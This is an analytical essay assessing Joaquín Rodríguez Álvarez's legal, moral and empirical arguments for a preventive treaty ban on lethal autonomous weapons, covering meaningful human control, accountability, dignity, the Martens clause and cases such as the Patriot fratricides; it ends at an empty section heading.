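# Joaquín Rodríguez Álvarez's arguments for a preventive ban on killer robots

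## Who Rodríguez Álvarez is and what he wants banned

Lethal autonomous weapons, or killer robots, can select and attack human targets without further human intervention once activated. Joaquín Rodríguez Álvarez, who teaches law at the Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona, has argued since 2018 for a preventive ban, a treaty that would prohibit these weapons before armies use them widely. His case centres on meaningful human control, the idea that a person should exercise real judgement over the choice of target and the use of force.

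He took his doctorate at the same university in 2015, with a thesis on technology, society and law, and he also works on environmental and animal law. He belongs to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), an academic group that Noel Sharkey, Jürgen Altmann, Peter Asaro and Rob Sparrow founded in 2009. He writes as an advocate, and in Spain he has coordinated Stop Killer Robots, the coalition of non-governmental organisations that campaigns for a treaty. According to the journal IDEES, he was among those who first promoted the campaign there. The research portal of the Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona lists him as leader or participant in four projects under the campaign's grant rounds between 2021 and 2025.

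Rodríguez Álvarez wrote much of his work on the subject with a co-author. He wrote *Inteligencia artificial y armas letales autónomas* (2018) with Roser Martínez-Quirante, who teaches administrative law at the same university and also belongs to ICRAC. They presented it in Madrid in March 2019, half an hour before ICRAC and four peace organisations presented the Stop Killer Robots campaign there, according to the programme in ICRAC's *Presentación de la Campaña Stop Killer Robots* (2019). Their English book, *Towards a New AI Race* (2019), builds on the Spanish one and has a foreword by Sharkey. Rodríguez Álvarez alone signed chapter III, on technology and society, and Martínez-Quirante alone signed chapter IV, on law. Both signed the epilogue. The introduction and chapter II carry no separate signature, so they are also by both. Rodríguez Álvarez alone wrote the article *La sociedad civil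 ante el desafío del armamento letal autónomo* (2022), in the Spanish journal PAPELES. In October 2025 he published a 20-page report, *Por una prohibición de las armas autónomas* ("For a ban on autonomous weapons"), with Pere Brunet Crosa, a retired professor of the Universitat Politècnica de Catalunya and a researcher at the Centre Delàs, a peace-research centre.

### The law and the forum

International humanitarian law, which includes the Geneva Conventions, limits how wars may be fought. It applies to autonomous weapons as to any other weapon, but no treaty deals with them specifically. The main forum where states discuss whether to write one is the 1980 UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The convention has five protocols so far, each on a particular kind of weapon or hazard, including one on incendiary weapons and one on blinding lasers. Campaigners want autonomous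 weapons banned preventively, as blinding lasers were.

The talks take place in a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), whose mandate requires it to adopt its report by consensus (United Nations, 2025). Stop Killer Robots exists largely to put pressure on those talks. Seven organisations agreed in New York in October 2012 to form it and launched it in London the following April; it now has more than 270 members working in over 70 countries, according to Digital Watch's *Stop Killer Robots*.

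### What makes a weapon autonomous

People control an ordinary armed drone remotely. They watch the video, decide that a particular vehicle or person is a target, and release the missile. An autonomous weapon needs no such decision after launch. It attacks when its sensors detect something that matches a stored description of a target. The trigger could be the shape of a vehicle or a person who fits a certain profile, according to Font Gregori (2024), who has also written with Rodríguez Álvarez. Whoever launches the weapon may know what kind of target it will hit, but not which one, or exactly where and when. Human Rights Watch (2024), a leading member of the campaign, likewise defines autonomous weapons by their ability to select a target and use lethal force once activated.

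Some defensive systems can also choose targets and fire by themselves. One is Phalanx, a gun that the US Navy mounts on ships to shoot down incoming missiles. It has an automatic mode because a crew may have only seconds to react. Martínez-Quirante and Rodríguez-Álvarez distinguish such systems from lethal autonomous weapons by their purpose, since an anti-missile shield is defensive, whereas a lethal autonomous weapon can identify and kill people. But they call the states' appeal to defence a "subterfuge", and they want rules that stop defensive technology from being used in weapons meant for people.

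Since states have agreed on no definition of autonomy, the two authors offer one of their own in chapter II. What they call an independent weapon has three marks:

- It moves by itself to places of its own choosing, which takes mobility, endurance and navigation.
- It selects targets and fires on them. This includes identifying possible targets, telling one category from another, ranking them and picking a suitable weapon.
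- It sets or changes its own objectives, using what it observes and what it receives from other machines, and it goes on learning and adapting.

The third mark is much harder to meet than the other two, because a machine could patrol a street and shoot everyone its software classed as a fighter without ever revising its orders. The authors themselves report that engineers agree nobody has yet built a totally independent system. A ban confined to weapons with all three marks would therefore leave out most of what worries campaigners.

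Their test for prohibition is different, and better. They ask what degree of artificial intelligence a weapon must have before the law should consider banning it, and answer that it depends on whether humans keep significant control in the different phases of the lethal action. They name the phases as implementation, validation and execution but don't define them. Implementation presumably covers setting the weapon up and giving it its task, validation covers confirming that the particular target is a proper one, and execution is the attack itself, including the chance to call it off. They add that control must exist both beforehand, through legal and technical limits that the system cannot ignore, and during the operation, through a human operator.

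The Reaper is a remotely piloted drone that British and American crews have flown over Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria from bases at home. The crew sets up the mission, identifies the target on a screen and fires. Because people control all three phases, Martínez-Quirante and Rodríguez-Álvarez class the Reaper as semi-autonomous. The ban would therefore not cover it, whatever one thinks of killing by drone.

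By contrast, the Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, fails on validation and execution, even though it does not set its own objectives and so lacks the third mark. It is a small flying bomb that circles over an area until it finds a radar signal, then dives into the source. Its operators choose the area and the kind of signal before launch, which gives them control over implementation, but nobody then confirms the particular radar or orders the dive. The later Harop carries a camera and a data link through which an operator can approve or abort an attack, so it could pass when used that way.

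These results are somewhat awkward for Martínez-Quirante and Rodríguez-Álvarez. The Harpy attacks radars, not people, so on a strict definition it is not a killer robot, although it may well kill the radar's crew. Phalanx in automatic mode also operates without human validation of each target, so the test, read literally, would prohibit it too. To allow Phalanx but ban a machine that hunts people, the test would need a further condition about the kind of target. Martínez-Quirante and Rodríguez-Álvarez could base one on their contrast between shields and weapons against people, but they do not include it in the test. Sharkey's foreword is less restrictive than their chapter, since he allows that autonomous weapons might comply with the law in very narrow circumstances, for example against military objects.

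### Can "meaningful human control" carry a ban?

Much depends on a phrase that no international agreement defines. Critics object that it is too vague for a prohibition, because each state can claim that its own weapons satisfy it. Sharkey partly supports this objection in the foreword, where he points out that a human "in the loop" could be someone who programmed the mission, someone who pressed a button to start it, or someone who deliberated over whether the target was legitimate. The US Department of Defense required "appropriate levels of human judgment" in its 2012 directive but did not define them. The weapons also lack an agreed description, so the Secretary-General's report in the United Nations' *Sistemas de armas autónomos letales* (2024) compiled the definitions and characterisations that states sent in.

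Ramos-Zaga makes a more radical criticism in *Insuficiencia estructural del control humano significativo en armas autónomas* (2025), arguing that human control is structurally insufficient however well lawyers define it, and wants to rebuild the rules on a basis less centred on the human being. CIDOB (2025), an international affairs institute in Barcelona, warns of a practical problem with human control called automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough. It adds that errors will increase if a person has only twenty seconds to decide whether a target is correct. Commanders who rely on the machine may also lose the habit of taking moral responsibility for their decisions. Rodríguez Álvarez cannot easily dismiss the concern about automation bias, since he used it himself in 2022 to explain how a missile-defence system with people in the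 loop shot down friendly aircraft.

The Stop Killer Robots campaign's *Elementos para un tratado sobre armas totalmente autónomas* (2019) offers the best reply to the charge of vagueness by breaking control down into components that a treaty could codify. Some concern the decision, including whether the operator understands the surroundings and the system and has enough time to deliberate. Others concern the technology, such as whether the weapon is predictable and whether a person can intervene after activation. The rest are operational limits on where the weapon may work, for how long and against what. Negotiators can write rules on each of these without first agreeing on a philosophy of control. Open-ended standards are also not unusual in this field. International humanitarian law forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm is "excessive" in relation to the expected military advantage,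 and no treaty sets a numerical threshold for "excessive".

This also partly answers the second criticism. An operator who has twenty seconds and no information except the machine's own suggestion does not have enough time to deliberate, and so lacks meaningful control. If most supervision turns out to be like that, more weapons fail the test, which is a reason for a wider ban rather than none. The criticism is more serious for weapons that a treaty would permit because a person supervises them. Negotiators can use the components to identify what they need to settle, such as how many seconds or how large an area, but not to settle it.

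### How much he would ban

Rodríguez Álvarez's texts differ on exactly what he would prohibit. His broadest proposal is in chapter III of the 2019 book, which he wrote alone. "Any type of weapon that uses artificial intelligence must be ruled out", he writes, and research on such weapons should stop until all its ethical implications are clear. Taken literally, this covers even weapons under human control, such as a missile that uses AI to filter noise from its radar while a person picks every target. The proposal is framed as a moratorium, but he sets no standard for deciding when the ethics are clear enough to lift it. A few pages later, he is more cautious about a narrower class of weapons, writing that the absolute prohibition of autonomous weapons "should be a possibility".

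With Martínez-Quirante he takes a different position. In their introduction they write that lethal autonomous weapons "with significant human control" already exist and urgently need regulation, and they give a Saudi armed drone as their example. The wording is confusing, because a weapon under significant human control is not autonomous in the sense that matters for their own test, but it is clear enough that they want to regulate weapons that people control. In line with this, their epilogue proposes agreements to prohibit research on completely autonomous lethal systems and their development, legal checks on weapons that remain under human control, and inspectors inside AI research centres. They add that they do not want to paralyse artificial intelligence as such. Their position comes close to what diplomats now call the two-tier approach, a treaty design that prohibits some autonomous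 weapons and regulates the rest.

In 2022, again writing alone, Rodríguez Álvarez called for a complete ban on the development, research and use of autonomous weapons, and on the use in weapons of algorithms that are not 100% reliable. The second demand is harder to defend, because no system that recognises objects from sensor data is right every time, so the ban would also cover much of the software in weapons that people aim and fire. It is also unclear how far the first demand extends. In the same article, he describes the campaign's goal as a ban on *completely* autonomous weapons, but he includes the Reaper and the Patriot anti-missile system in a count of autonomous weapons while calling both semi-autonomous. He clearly warns, however, that agreeing on tactical and operational rules for these weapons would mean accepting in practice that they exist.

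That position went further than his own coalition's. Stop Killer Robots had already proposed in 2019 to prohibit some systems and to place positive obligations on the use of all others that select and attack targets, and CIVICUS Lens' *Killer robots* reports that the campaign favours a two-tier treaty. The International Committee of the Red Cross (2026) says more explicitly that it aims to prevent the use of the most unacceptable autonomous weapons, not to ban them all.

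His most recent work in Geneva is closer to theirs. He attended the expert group's session of 2 to 6 March 2026 as an academic observer and helped prepare ICRAC's proposals, according to the Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona's *The Faculty of Law participates in the CCW GGE sessions in Geneva* (2026). ICRAC asked, "at a minimum", for a prohibition on systems that cannot guarantee adequate human control, positive obligations to ensure meaningful human judgement, and transparency, oversight and accountability. That minimum leaves room for wider demands, and the title of his 2025 report with Brunet still calls for an unqualified ban on autonomous weapons. But all these texts support prohibiting weapons that select and attack people without meaningful human control, and this is the version of his demand most likely to withstand criticism. The bans on all military AI and on imperfect algorithms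 would need a separate defence, which he has barely offered.

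## Legal and moral reasons for a ban

In 2022 Rodríguez Álvarez made a two-paragraph legal case for a ban, starting from two duties in international humanitarian law. Distinction requires attackers to target only combatants and military objectives, never civilians as such. Proportionality forbids excessive civilian harm. He writes that autonomous weapons have serious problems with both duties. He doesn't specify these problems, but they are well known.

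Distinction is difficult because a person's legal status is not visible. A camera can pick out a man with a rifle, but he may be a fighter, a policeman or a farmer guarding his goats. A fighter who is wounded or trying to surrender stops being a lawful target, although he wears the same uniform. When soldiers can settle such cases, they do so by inferring intentions from behaviour. Proportionality is harder still. A commander has to weigh civilian deaths against military gain, which have no common unit, and the gain changes during the battle. A bridge may have great military value when the enemy is about to cross it and none the next morning. Software can estimate how many people a blast will kill, but it is much less clear how it could estimate the bridge's military value.

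Rodríguez Álvarez argues that autonomous weapons are "by definition" less predictable than others because most of them rely on heuristic processes, shortcuts that usually give a good answer but do not guarantee one. He adds that nobody can trace how such a system reached a decision, which he calls the black-box effect. For example, a neural network trained on pictures of vehicles identifies a tank using numerical weights, not a written rule that a lawyer could read. Engineers can record the network's inputs and outputs and still be unable to explain the result.

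Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) obliges states to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. Rodríguez Álvarez argues that it is unclear how anyone, in countries with high or low technology, could guarantee the quality of this review for a weapon whose decisions reviewers can neither predict nor trace. Reviewers can measure how an artillery shell behaves on a test range and infer how it will behave in war, but they cannot make that inference for such a weapon. Countries with low technology are presumably worse off, since they would be buying weapons that they lack the laboratories to test.

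"By definition" is too strong, because the black box is a feature of learned systems and a weapon can be autonomous without one. The Harpy, for example, looks for known kinds of radar signal, and a reviewer can check which ones. Testing could also justify approving a weapon whose workings can't be explained. Regulators license medicines that nobody fully understands if the trials go well, and an army could likewise test a target recogniser on thousands of scenes and report how often it fails.

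But conditions in war may differ from those in the trials. The US Department of Defense's 2012 directive lists jamming, decoys and other enemy countermeasures among the possible causes of failure, and an enemy has a strong incentive to invent new ones. Opposing algorithms, each secret from the other side, could also interact in ways that neither army had tested. If a weapon keeps learning after its review, it is no longer quite the weapon that the army's lawyers approved. The argument is therefore strong against learned systems in open and contested places, but fairly weak against simple systems.

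### What Sharkey wrote first

Most of this reasoning is Noel Sharkey's. In his foreword to the 2019 book by Martínez-Quirante and Rodríguez-Álvarez, he writes that for the foreseeable future nobody can guarantee that autonomous weapons will fully comply with humanitarian law, "except perhaps in some very narrowly subscribed circumstances". He also raises distinction and proportionality, says the weapons are by definition less predictable, and doubts the quality of Article 36 reviews "for both hi-tech and lo-tech nations". In 2022 Rodríguez Álvarez makes the same points in the same order and in nearly the same words, leaving "lo-tech" in English. His notes cite the 2019 book and a report from the Centre Delàs but don't name Sharkey. The Spanish wording may date from 2018, since the first book by Martínez Quirante and Rodríguez Álvarez already had a prologue by Sharkey.

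Rodríguez Álvarez adds the point about heuristics and the black box, which he had already made with his usual co-author, Martínez Quirante, in *Ante el abismo del Armamento Autónomo* (2021). They wrote first that tracing a decision "may" become impossible, and later in the same text that it is impossible to explain how an AI system reached a particular decision. A year later, writing alone, he made only the stronger claim.

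Rodríguez Álvarez keeps Sharkey's exception for narrow circumstances but leaves out the examples, which include attacks on military objects and, in a note, an autonomous drone that an army sends to fixed coordinates in place of a cruise missile. Yet he calls for a complete ban in the same article. If some uses could be lawful, failure to comply with the law is no reason to ban them. He would need another reason, such as a fear that armies would stretch a narrow permission, and he doesn't give one here.

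### If machines obey the law better than soldiers

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, has argued that well-designed military robots could cause fewer civilian casualties than human soldiers do. A robot can hold its fire longer because it has no life to lose, it may have better sensors, and it doesn't panic or take revenge. Martínez-Quirante presents Arkin's case in her chapter IV and accepts that these advantages are real, but doesn't consider them decisive.

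Sharkey answers that nobody yet knows how to build a machine that complies with the law. He compares the project with robot football, whose researchers hope to beat the human world champions by 2050. If they fail, they will still have learned useful things about sensing and control. But if an army spends its budget on autonomous weapons that turn out not to comply with the law, it will own an arsenal of them, and in a serious war it may prefer to loosen the rules. Sharkey says this happened with aerial bombardment and submarine warfare.

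That is a good reason for caution, but it depends on the state of the technology. Sharkey defines the "foreseeable future" as whatever follows from current technology, research projects and evidence, so the claim needs reassessing as these change. Rodríguez Álvarez repeated it in 2022 without new evidence, and AI has improved enormously since. In chapter III he also complains that nobody can guarantee the reliability of such weapons "100%". No soldier could meet that standard either, so it is fairer to compare the weapons with the soldiers who would otherwise do the same job.

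If Arkin is right, and a machine makes one unlawful attack where a platoon would have made five, then distinction and proportionality become arguments for using the machine, and a ban would lead to more civilian deaths. The concern about Article 36 would also weaken, since a long record of good performance is what a reviewer would want. The remaining questions would be who is responsible for the one unlawful attack, and whether a machine should decide to kill at all, even if it decides well. Rodríguez-Álvarez seems to have expected something like this. In 2019 he wrote that governments can always counter a legal argument by appealing to national security, and reported that many writers consider ethics harder to alter.

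### A strike on a bus

Rodríguez Álvarez bases his accountability argument on the Nuremberg trials, which held individuals criminally responsible for war crimes and crimes against humanity. He takes from them the principle that where there are civilian victims, it must be possible to hold some person responsible. He considers this firmer legal ground than the Martens clause. As worded, the principle is too broad, because the law tolerates civilian deaths that are not excessive, and causing them is not a crime. The defensible version is that some person must answer for *unlawful* deaths. There is an accountability gap when a machine kills unlawfully and nobody can fairly be held responsible.

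The joint introduction to the 2019 book describes how the Saudi-led coalition killed dozens of children on a bus in Yemen in August 2018. People controlled that attack. An army could instead release a loitering weapon, trained to recognise trucks full of troops, over a road that an armed group uses to move its fighters. The weapon could misidentify a school bus as a troop truck, dive, and kill thirty children.

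The commander who ordered the weapon's release meant to hit fighters, so the obvious war crime under the Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court, does not apply, because it requires intentionally directing an attack against civilians. The doctrine of command responsibility makes superiors liable if they knew or should have known of their subordinates' crimes and failed to prevent or punish them, but it fits badly because a weapon is not a subordinate and cannot commit a crime. A court could probably convict a commander who released the weapon knowing that it confused buses with trucks, but it could hardly convict one who had read a test report that showed no faults.

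The programmer trained the software two years earlier and did not know where the army would use it. Unless she hid a known fault, she had no criminal intent. The manufacturer is a company, and the International Criminal Court tries only natural persons. The families could sue it over a defective product, but Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015), which Martínez-Quirante quotes, describes civil liability as virtually impossible, at least in the United States. The law there gives immunity to the military and its contractors, and defects are hard to prove.

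That leaves the state, the most promising defendant. Under Additional Protocol I, a state is responsible for everything members of its armed forces do, and it owes compensation for breaches. The families don't have to prove that any particular officer was guilty. Juan Manuel Rodríguez (2025), in *La regulación de la inteligencia artificial y la responsabilidad de los Estados*, likewise uses humanitarian law and international law more generally to decide responsibility while no special rules exist. But a state cannot go to prison, and the families may have no court in which to sue it.

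The law has always left some terrible mistakes without a culprit. A human pilot who killed thirty people after honestly and reasonably mistaking a bus carrying children for a troop carrier would escape conviction. A pilot who saw the children and fired anyway would be a murderer. But if an autonomous weapon fired after its sensors had clearly recorded the children, the same thirty people would die and possibly nobody would have a guilty mind. In *Informe del Relator Especial sobre las ejecuciones extrajudiciales, sumarias o arbitrarias* (2013), written for the UN Human Rights Council, Christof Heyns warned that deploying such weapons might be unacceptable because an adequate system of legal responsibility may not be possible.

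States could try to close the gap by assigning responsibility in law. In 2017 Julio Herraiz, Spain's ambassador at the Geneva talks, proposed building in technical features that make it easier to attribute responsibility. The operator and anyone who ordered an unlawful use would be held responsible. Rodríguez-Álvarez quotes, without objection, a passage from *The Economist* stating that those who bring a weapon to the battlefield "must remain on the hook for its actions". If the law adopted that rule, there would always be somebody to blame, and he doesn't explain why the rule would not be enough.

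His best answer is that blame must be fair. If the weapon really is unpredictable, the rule punishes a commander for an outcome nobody could foresee. If it is predictable, the commander can foresee what it will do, and ordinary law already applies to him. The accountability argument therefore depends heavily on the earlier argument about prediction. One could also argue that releasing an unpredictable weapon is itself the offence. That seems right, but the law would then need a limit on unpredictability, and weapons under that limit could be permitted.

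### Dignity

In chapter III, Rodríguez Álvarez writes that nothing can ethically justify delegating the ability to kill to such systems, "neither the efficiency, nor the cost nor even the protection of own soldiers". In 2022 he again ties the ethical question to delegation and says that it concerns the value of human life and dignity. He gives his fullest reason in a joint 2021 text with Martínez Quirante, where they argue that an AI system is a simulation, not a self-aware being, and therefore cannot understand what a human life is worth or be a moral agent. They call the dignity of human life a "metajuridical" concept, one that stands above any particular law.

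This argument doesn't depend on error rates. Someone who accepts it will object to a machine that makes one mistake as much as to one that makes five, so Arkin's reply doesn't refute it.

Martínez-Quirante treats the subject more fully. In chapter IV and again in *La nueva huida del derecho administrativo a través de la Inteligencia Artificial* (2021), she follows the philosopher Patrick Lin in discussing a 2005 German law that allowed the armed forces to shoot down a hijacked airliner to save people on the ground. The Federal Constitutional Court struck it down in 2006 because it treated the passengers as objects, as parts of the aircraft. She argues that autonomous weapons do the same when they reduce people to bytes of information. In chapter IV she also takes up Heyns's argument, based on Kant, that a victim should be able to appeal to the humanity of the person about to kill him. She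 recalls the informal truces of the First World War, when soldiers in opposing trenches spared one another without orders, which she thinks no machine would have done.

The German case supports her argument less than she supposes. Under the 2005 law, the defence minister would have given the order and a pilot would have fired, so humans would have made the decision from start to finish. The court still found that it violated the passengers' dignity. The judgment therefore supports a rule against treating innocent people as objects, but not a rule that only people may decide to kill.

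A victim cannot appeal to the humanity of a cruise missile or an autonomous drone either, since neither can understand what a life is worth. The crew that launches the missile from a ship may never see the people it hits, and gunners also fire at map coordinates. If these deaths are compatible with dignity, it is hard to see how a death caused by an autonomous weapon violates it.

Rodríguez Álvarez could reply that dignity concerns the decision, not the instrument. Somebody chose the missile's target and could have refused to, whereas nobody chose the bus. I think this is the right reply, but it commits him to a narrower objection. A gunner who shells a wood hasn't considered any individual in it either. At most, he has judged that firing on that place at that time is justified. A commander who sends an autonomous weapon into a small area for ten minutes, knowing that only enemy tanks are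 there, has made much the same judgement, but one who releases it over a province for a week has not. So on this reading, the dignity argument counts against weapons that leave a great deal undecided at launch, but gives little reason to object to those that leave almost nothing undecided.

Even where the dignity argument does apply, if the machine kills fewer civilians, a ban means that some people die who would otherwise have lived. Rodríguez-Álvarez says that the safety of one's own soldiers cannot justify delegation. He doesn't mention the safety of the other side's civilians, which is a harder case for his argument.

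### The Martens clause

Many campaigners would invoke the Martens clause of the 1899 Hague Convention, which places people in cases that no treaty covers under the protection of the principles of humanity and the demands of the public conscience. The clause seems ideal for a new weapon that most people find repugnant. TEDIC (2022), in a Spanish-language guide to the Stop Killer Robots campaign, lists it among the legal arguments, and Marcos López Oneto (2024), in *Armas autónomas, inteligencia artificial y deshumanización digital*, calls its connection with the law of artificial intelligence necessary and essential.

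Unusually for an advocate of a ban, Rodríguez-Álvarez is unconvinced by the argument from the Martens Clause. In chapter III he objects that the clause has no single accepted interpretation. He lists judgments that considered it, from a Gestapo official's appeal in Norway in 1946 to the International Court of Justice's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, and says that none recognised the laws of humanity or the public conscience as new and independent rights. He concludes that the clause is only a general declaration of humanitarian principles and a guide to interpreting other rules. He also repeats the political scientist Michael Horowitz's objection that public conscience is too ambiguous and malleable. In surveys published in 2016, Horowitz found that Americans became much more willing to use autonomous weapons when these would protect American troops.

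Human Rights Watch (2016) takes the opposite view in arguing for a preventive ban. It argues that because no existing law deals specifically with these weapons, the clause obliges states to consider humanity and public conscience when judging whether the weapons are legal, and that both favour a ban. Its 2018 report *Heed the Call* bases its case on the clause, citing opinion polls and statements by governments and scientists as evidence of what the public conscience requires.

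Human Rights Watch treats the clause as something that states must weigh, and Rodríguez-Álvarez accepts it as a guide to interpretation, so their positions are closer than they seem. They differ over how much force it has where no specific rule exists, and the nuclear opinion supports his view. The judges called the clause an effective means of addressing rapid changes in military technology, but found no comprehensive and universal ban on nuclear weapons in existing law. If the clause could not prohibit those, it is unlikely to prohibit drones by itself. It can still help persuade states that they should write a treaty, which is mostly how campaigners use it. Martínez-Quirante takes a middle position, since she wants to strengthen the clause before relying on it.

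In 2019 Rodríguez Álvarez called public opinion malleable, but in 2022 he appealed to it himself, citing Ipsos polls as showing an "overwhelming" majority for a ban. He did not mention the clause there.

### Research as conspiracy to commit genocide

Rodríguez-Álvarez's most extreme legal suggestion is that it should be possible to interpret merely researching autonomous weapons as conspiracy to commit genocide, because they can become weapons of mass destruction. He refers to the International Criminal Court "and its treaty" as the basis.

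The Genocide Convention of 1948 does not support treating work on killer robots as conspiracy to commit genocide. It defines genocide as certain acts, such as killing, committed with the intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, in whole or in part, as such. Conspirators must agree to commit genocide and share that intent. An engineer who teaches a drone to recognise tanks has made no such agreement, even if she suspects that somebody may one day misuse her work. The Rome Statute is an even weaker basis, because its drafters left out conspiracy to commit genocide as a separate crime.

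A weapon's destructive power can't substitute for genocidal intent. In the same 1996 opinion, the International Court of Justice said that the prohibition of genocide would be relevant to nuclear weapons only if their use involved the intent to destroy a group as such. Research would qualify, for example, if a government that planned to exterminate a minority hired a laboratory to build drones that pick out its members by their faces, and the scientists shared the government's intent. They would be guilty because of that intent, and equally guilty if they had supplied machetes instead of drones.

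Martínez-Quirante's related proposal is legally sounder. She wants states to enact new conspiracy offences covering the development of AI weapons for non-defensive purposes. Legislators can create such offences, but a court cannot read them into the Genocide Convention, which requires intent to destroy a people. Calling them genocide adds only alarm. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 is a better model because it prohibits the development of chemical weapons and obliges its members to criminalise violations, without presuming that violators have genocidal intent.

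## Evidence from accidents and from the spread of autonomous weapons

Much of Rodríguez Álvarez's legal case depends on the factual claims that machines fail in ways nobody foresees and that the people supervising them often don't notice. His main evidence comes from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when the US Army's Patriot missiles shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people.

### The Patriot

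In 2022 Rodríguez Álvarez wrote that the Patriot destroyed a British fighter on the third day of the invasion and an American aircraft three days later. The first date is right, at least by Greenwich time. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) puts the loss of the Tornado and its two crew at 23:48 on 22 March, which was already 23 March in Kuwait. But The Register (2004) reports that the American aircraft, a Navy F/A-18C, went down on 2 April, about ten days after the Tornado. The error matters a little, because the longer gap gave the army more time to correct whatever had gone wrong.

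The Tornado was returning from Iraq and descending towards its base. The Patriot's computer, which compares flight paths with stored descriptions of threats, classified it as an anti-radiation missile, the kind that homes in on radar. The criteria were very broad because they covered such missiles worldwide, not just the threat from Iraq. The battery then sent a radio challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically. The Tornado did not answer, probably because the power supply to its transponder had failed without warning the crew. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted challenge that all coalition aircraft used.

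The Patriot's operators had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and they fired. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. They also knew little about the other aircraft around them, because their communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States. The inquiry calls the battery "autonomous" because it was operating without that equipment, not because machines were making decisions.

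Caplin (2004), the minister who presented the findings to Parliament, said that no single cause was to blame. Rodríguez Álvarez gives only one, heavy dependence on artificial intelligence, which he explains by automation bias. But the Patriot was not a black box, since it applied fixed criteria and investigators could say which ones were too loose. The operators also checked the machine's suggestion rather than simply accepting it, but the only independent test they had failed as well. Rodríguez Álvarez is more convincing when he adds that excessive trust in machines is socially constructed, since the army had taught the operators to trust the system too much.

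The ministry recommended improvements in engineering and procedure, including a cockpit warning for every kind of transponder failure, a check with controllers after take-off and closer planning of airspace. The case also shows that a person who has one minute to decide whether to press a button may have only nominal control. It is weaker evidence for a ban, because the Patriot had operators, and a ban on weapons without them would not have saved the Tornado. A supporter of automation could even argue that software with tighter criteria would not have fired. Rodríguez Álvarez could answer that an unsupervised weapon with the Patriot's criteria would also have fired, and that the army would have had no operator to train to doubt it.

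### The Boeing 737 MAX

Martínez-Quirante and Rodríguez-Álvarez also cite two airliner crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, which killed 346 people in total. Boeing had fitted the 737 MAX with MCAS, a system that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was close to stalling. MCAS relied on a single sensor, which gave false readings on both flights, and it pushed the nose down again after the pilots had pulled it up.

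The book describes MCAS as software with artificial intelligence, and in chapter III Rodríguez-Álvarez writes that the Indonesian pilot seems to have been unable to override or disconnect it. But MCAS followed a simple fixed rule, and pilots could cut the power to the motor it used. Another crew did so in the same Lion Air aircraft the day before the crash and landed safely. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, though, so the crew who died didn't know what was pushing the nose down. The Ethiopian pilots cut the power but then could not move the tail surface by hand at high speed. When the power came back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

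Boeing changed MCAS so that it compares two sensors, acts only once and never overpowers the pilots. Regulators began letting the aircraft fly again in late 2020. The crashes are therefore evidence for better engineering and honest instructions to operators, and hardly anyone concluded that airliners should do without automation.

The two authors reason that if software can do this in an airliner, it could do worse in a weapon. This argument has some merit. Regulators grounded the 737 MAX within days of the second crash, and investigators had the flight recorders. An army whose weapon fails behind enemy lines may never recover the wreckage, and it has reasons to keep quiet about what it learns. Faults could therefore last longer and kill more people before anyone corrected them. Still, a government could respond to this risk with compulsory testing and reporting instead of a ban.

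### Three myths and a police camera

In Chapter III, Rodríguez-Álvarez also blames three myths for people's readiness to trust machines: that technology is like us, that it is neutral and that it is reliable. His example of the first is Sophia, a talking robot that Saudi Arabia made a citizen in 2017. He even objects to the phrase "machine learning", because it suggests a mind that learns. He cites Facebook's advertising system, which produced a category for "Jew haters", as evidence against neutrality, and argues that technology amplifies the will and prejudices of the people who make and use it.

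In 2022 he described how prejudice can enter a system through its training data. A face-recognition system may fail to identify a Black woman because the data included nobody like her, whether the engineers left such people out on purpose or never thought of them. Similarly, a weapon trained on images of fighters from one war might mistake the ordinary clothes of another region for a uniform. More varied images would help, so this is partly an engineering problem, but an army can't collect images of an enemy it has not yet met.

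Against reliability, Rodríguez-Álvarez quotes Noel Sharkey's summary of figures from Big Brother Watch, a British civil liberties group. When British police used face recognition to look for criminals in crowds, 95% of the people it picked out were the wrong ones. At the Notting Hill Carnival in London it was right only 2% of the time. (By the time of Martínez Quirante and Rodríguez, in *El lado oscuro de la Inteligencia artificial*, the carnival had moved to "Candem" and acquired the 95% average.)

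Software can produce such a figure even if it judges nearly every face correctly. Suppose that 100,000 people attend a carnival and ten of them are on a police list. A system that finds all ten and wrongly flags one in 500 of the others will pick out about 210 people, of whom 200 are innocent. It has judged 99.8% of the innocent people correctly, yet 95% of its alarms are false. Police can apologise to the 200 innocent people, but a weapon that fires at every match would kill them.

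So the statistic supports his case more than he explains, but only where targets are rare among civilians. On a plain with a hundred enemy tanks and one tractor, the same error rate would do far less harm. He also claims that machines make mistakes "even more frequently than we do", but he doesn't offer the comparison with police officers or soldiers needed to support this. The figures are from 2018, and recognition software has improved greatly since.

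The 2020 article usefully revises the myths. The first becomes the belief that a machine will behave ethically if engineers code it correctly, which is close to what Ronald Arkin proposes. On the third, the two authors now concede that AI may be more reliable than people in very specific analyses. Recognising a known radar signal is presumably one of them.

### Approval in Gaza

Brunet (2025), writing without Rodríguez Álvarez, argues in *Science, new technologies and armed conflict* that automation bias contributed to the enormous number of civilian deaths in the war in Gaza. He names three Israeli systems, Lavender, Gospel and Where's Daddy, which helped officers choose people and buildings to attack by recommending targets. Brunet says that decision-support software cannot work with people entirely out of the process. A treaty that prohibited only weapons able to select and attack targets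 by themselves would therefore not cover any of the three.

It is also hard to say how much of the killing was due to people trusting the machine too much. Brunet quotes an Israeli intelligence officer who did not want to waste expensive bombs on "unimportant people". The officer was describing a choice about which bombs to use and whose deaths to accept, not deference to a computer, and an army could make the same choice with a list drawn up on paper. Software makes the list longer and the approvals faster, which is a good reason to regulate it. But if commanders want quick approvals, requiring a person to approve each strike will not protect civilians much.

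### How many autonomous weapons are there?

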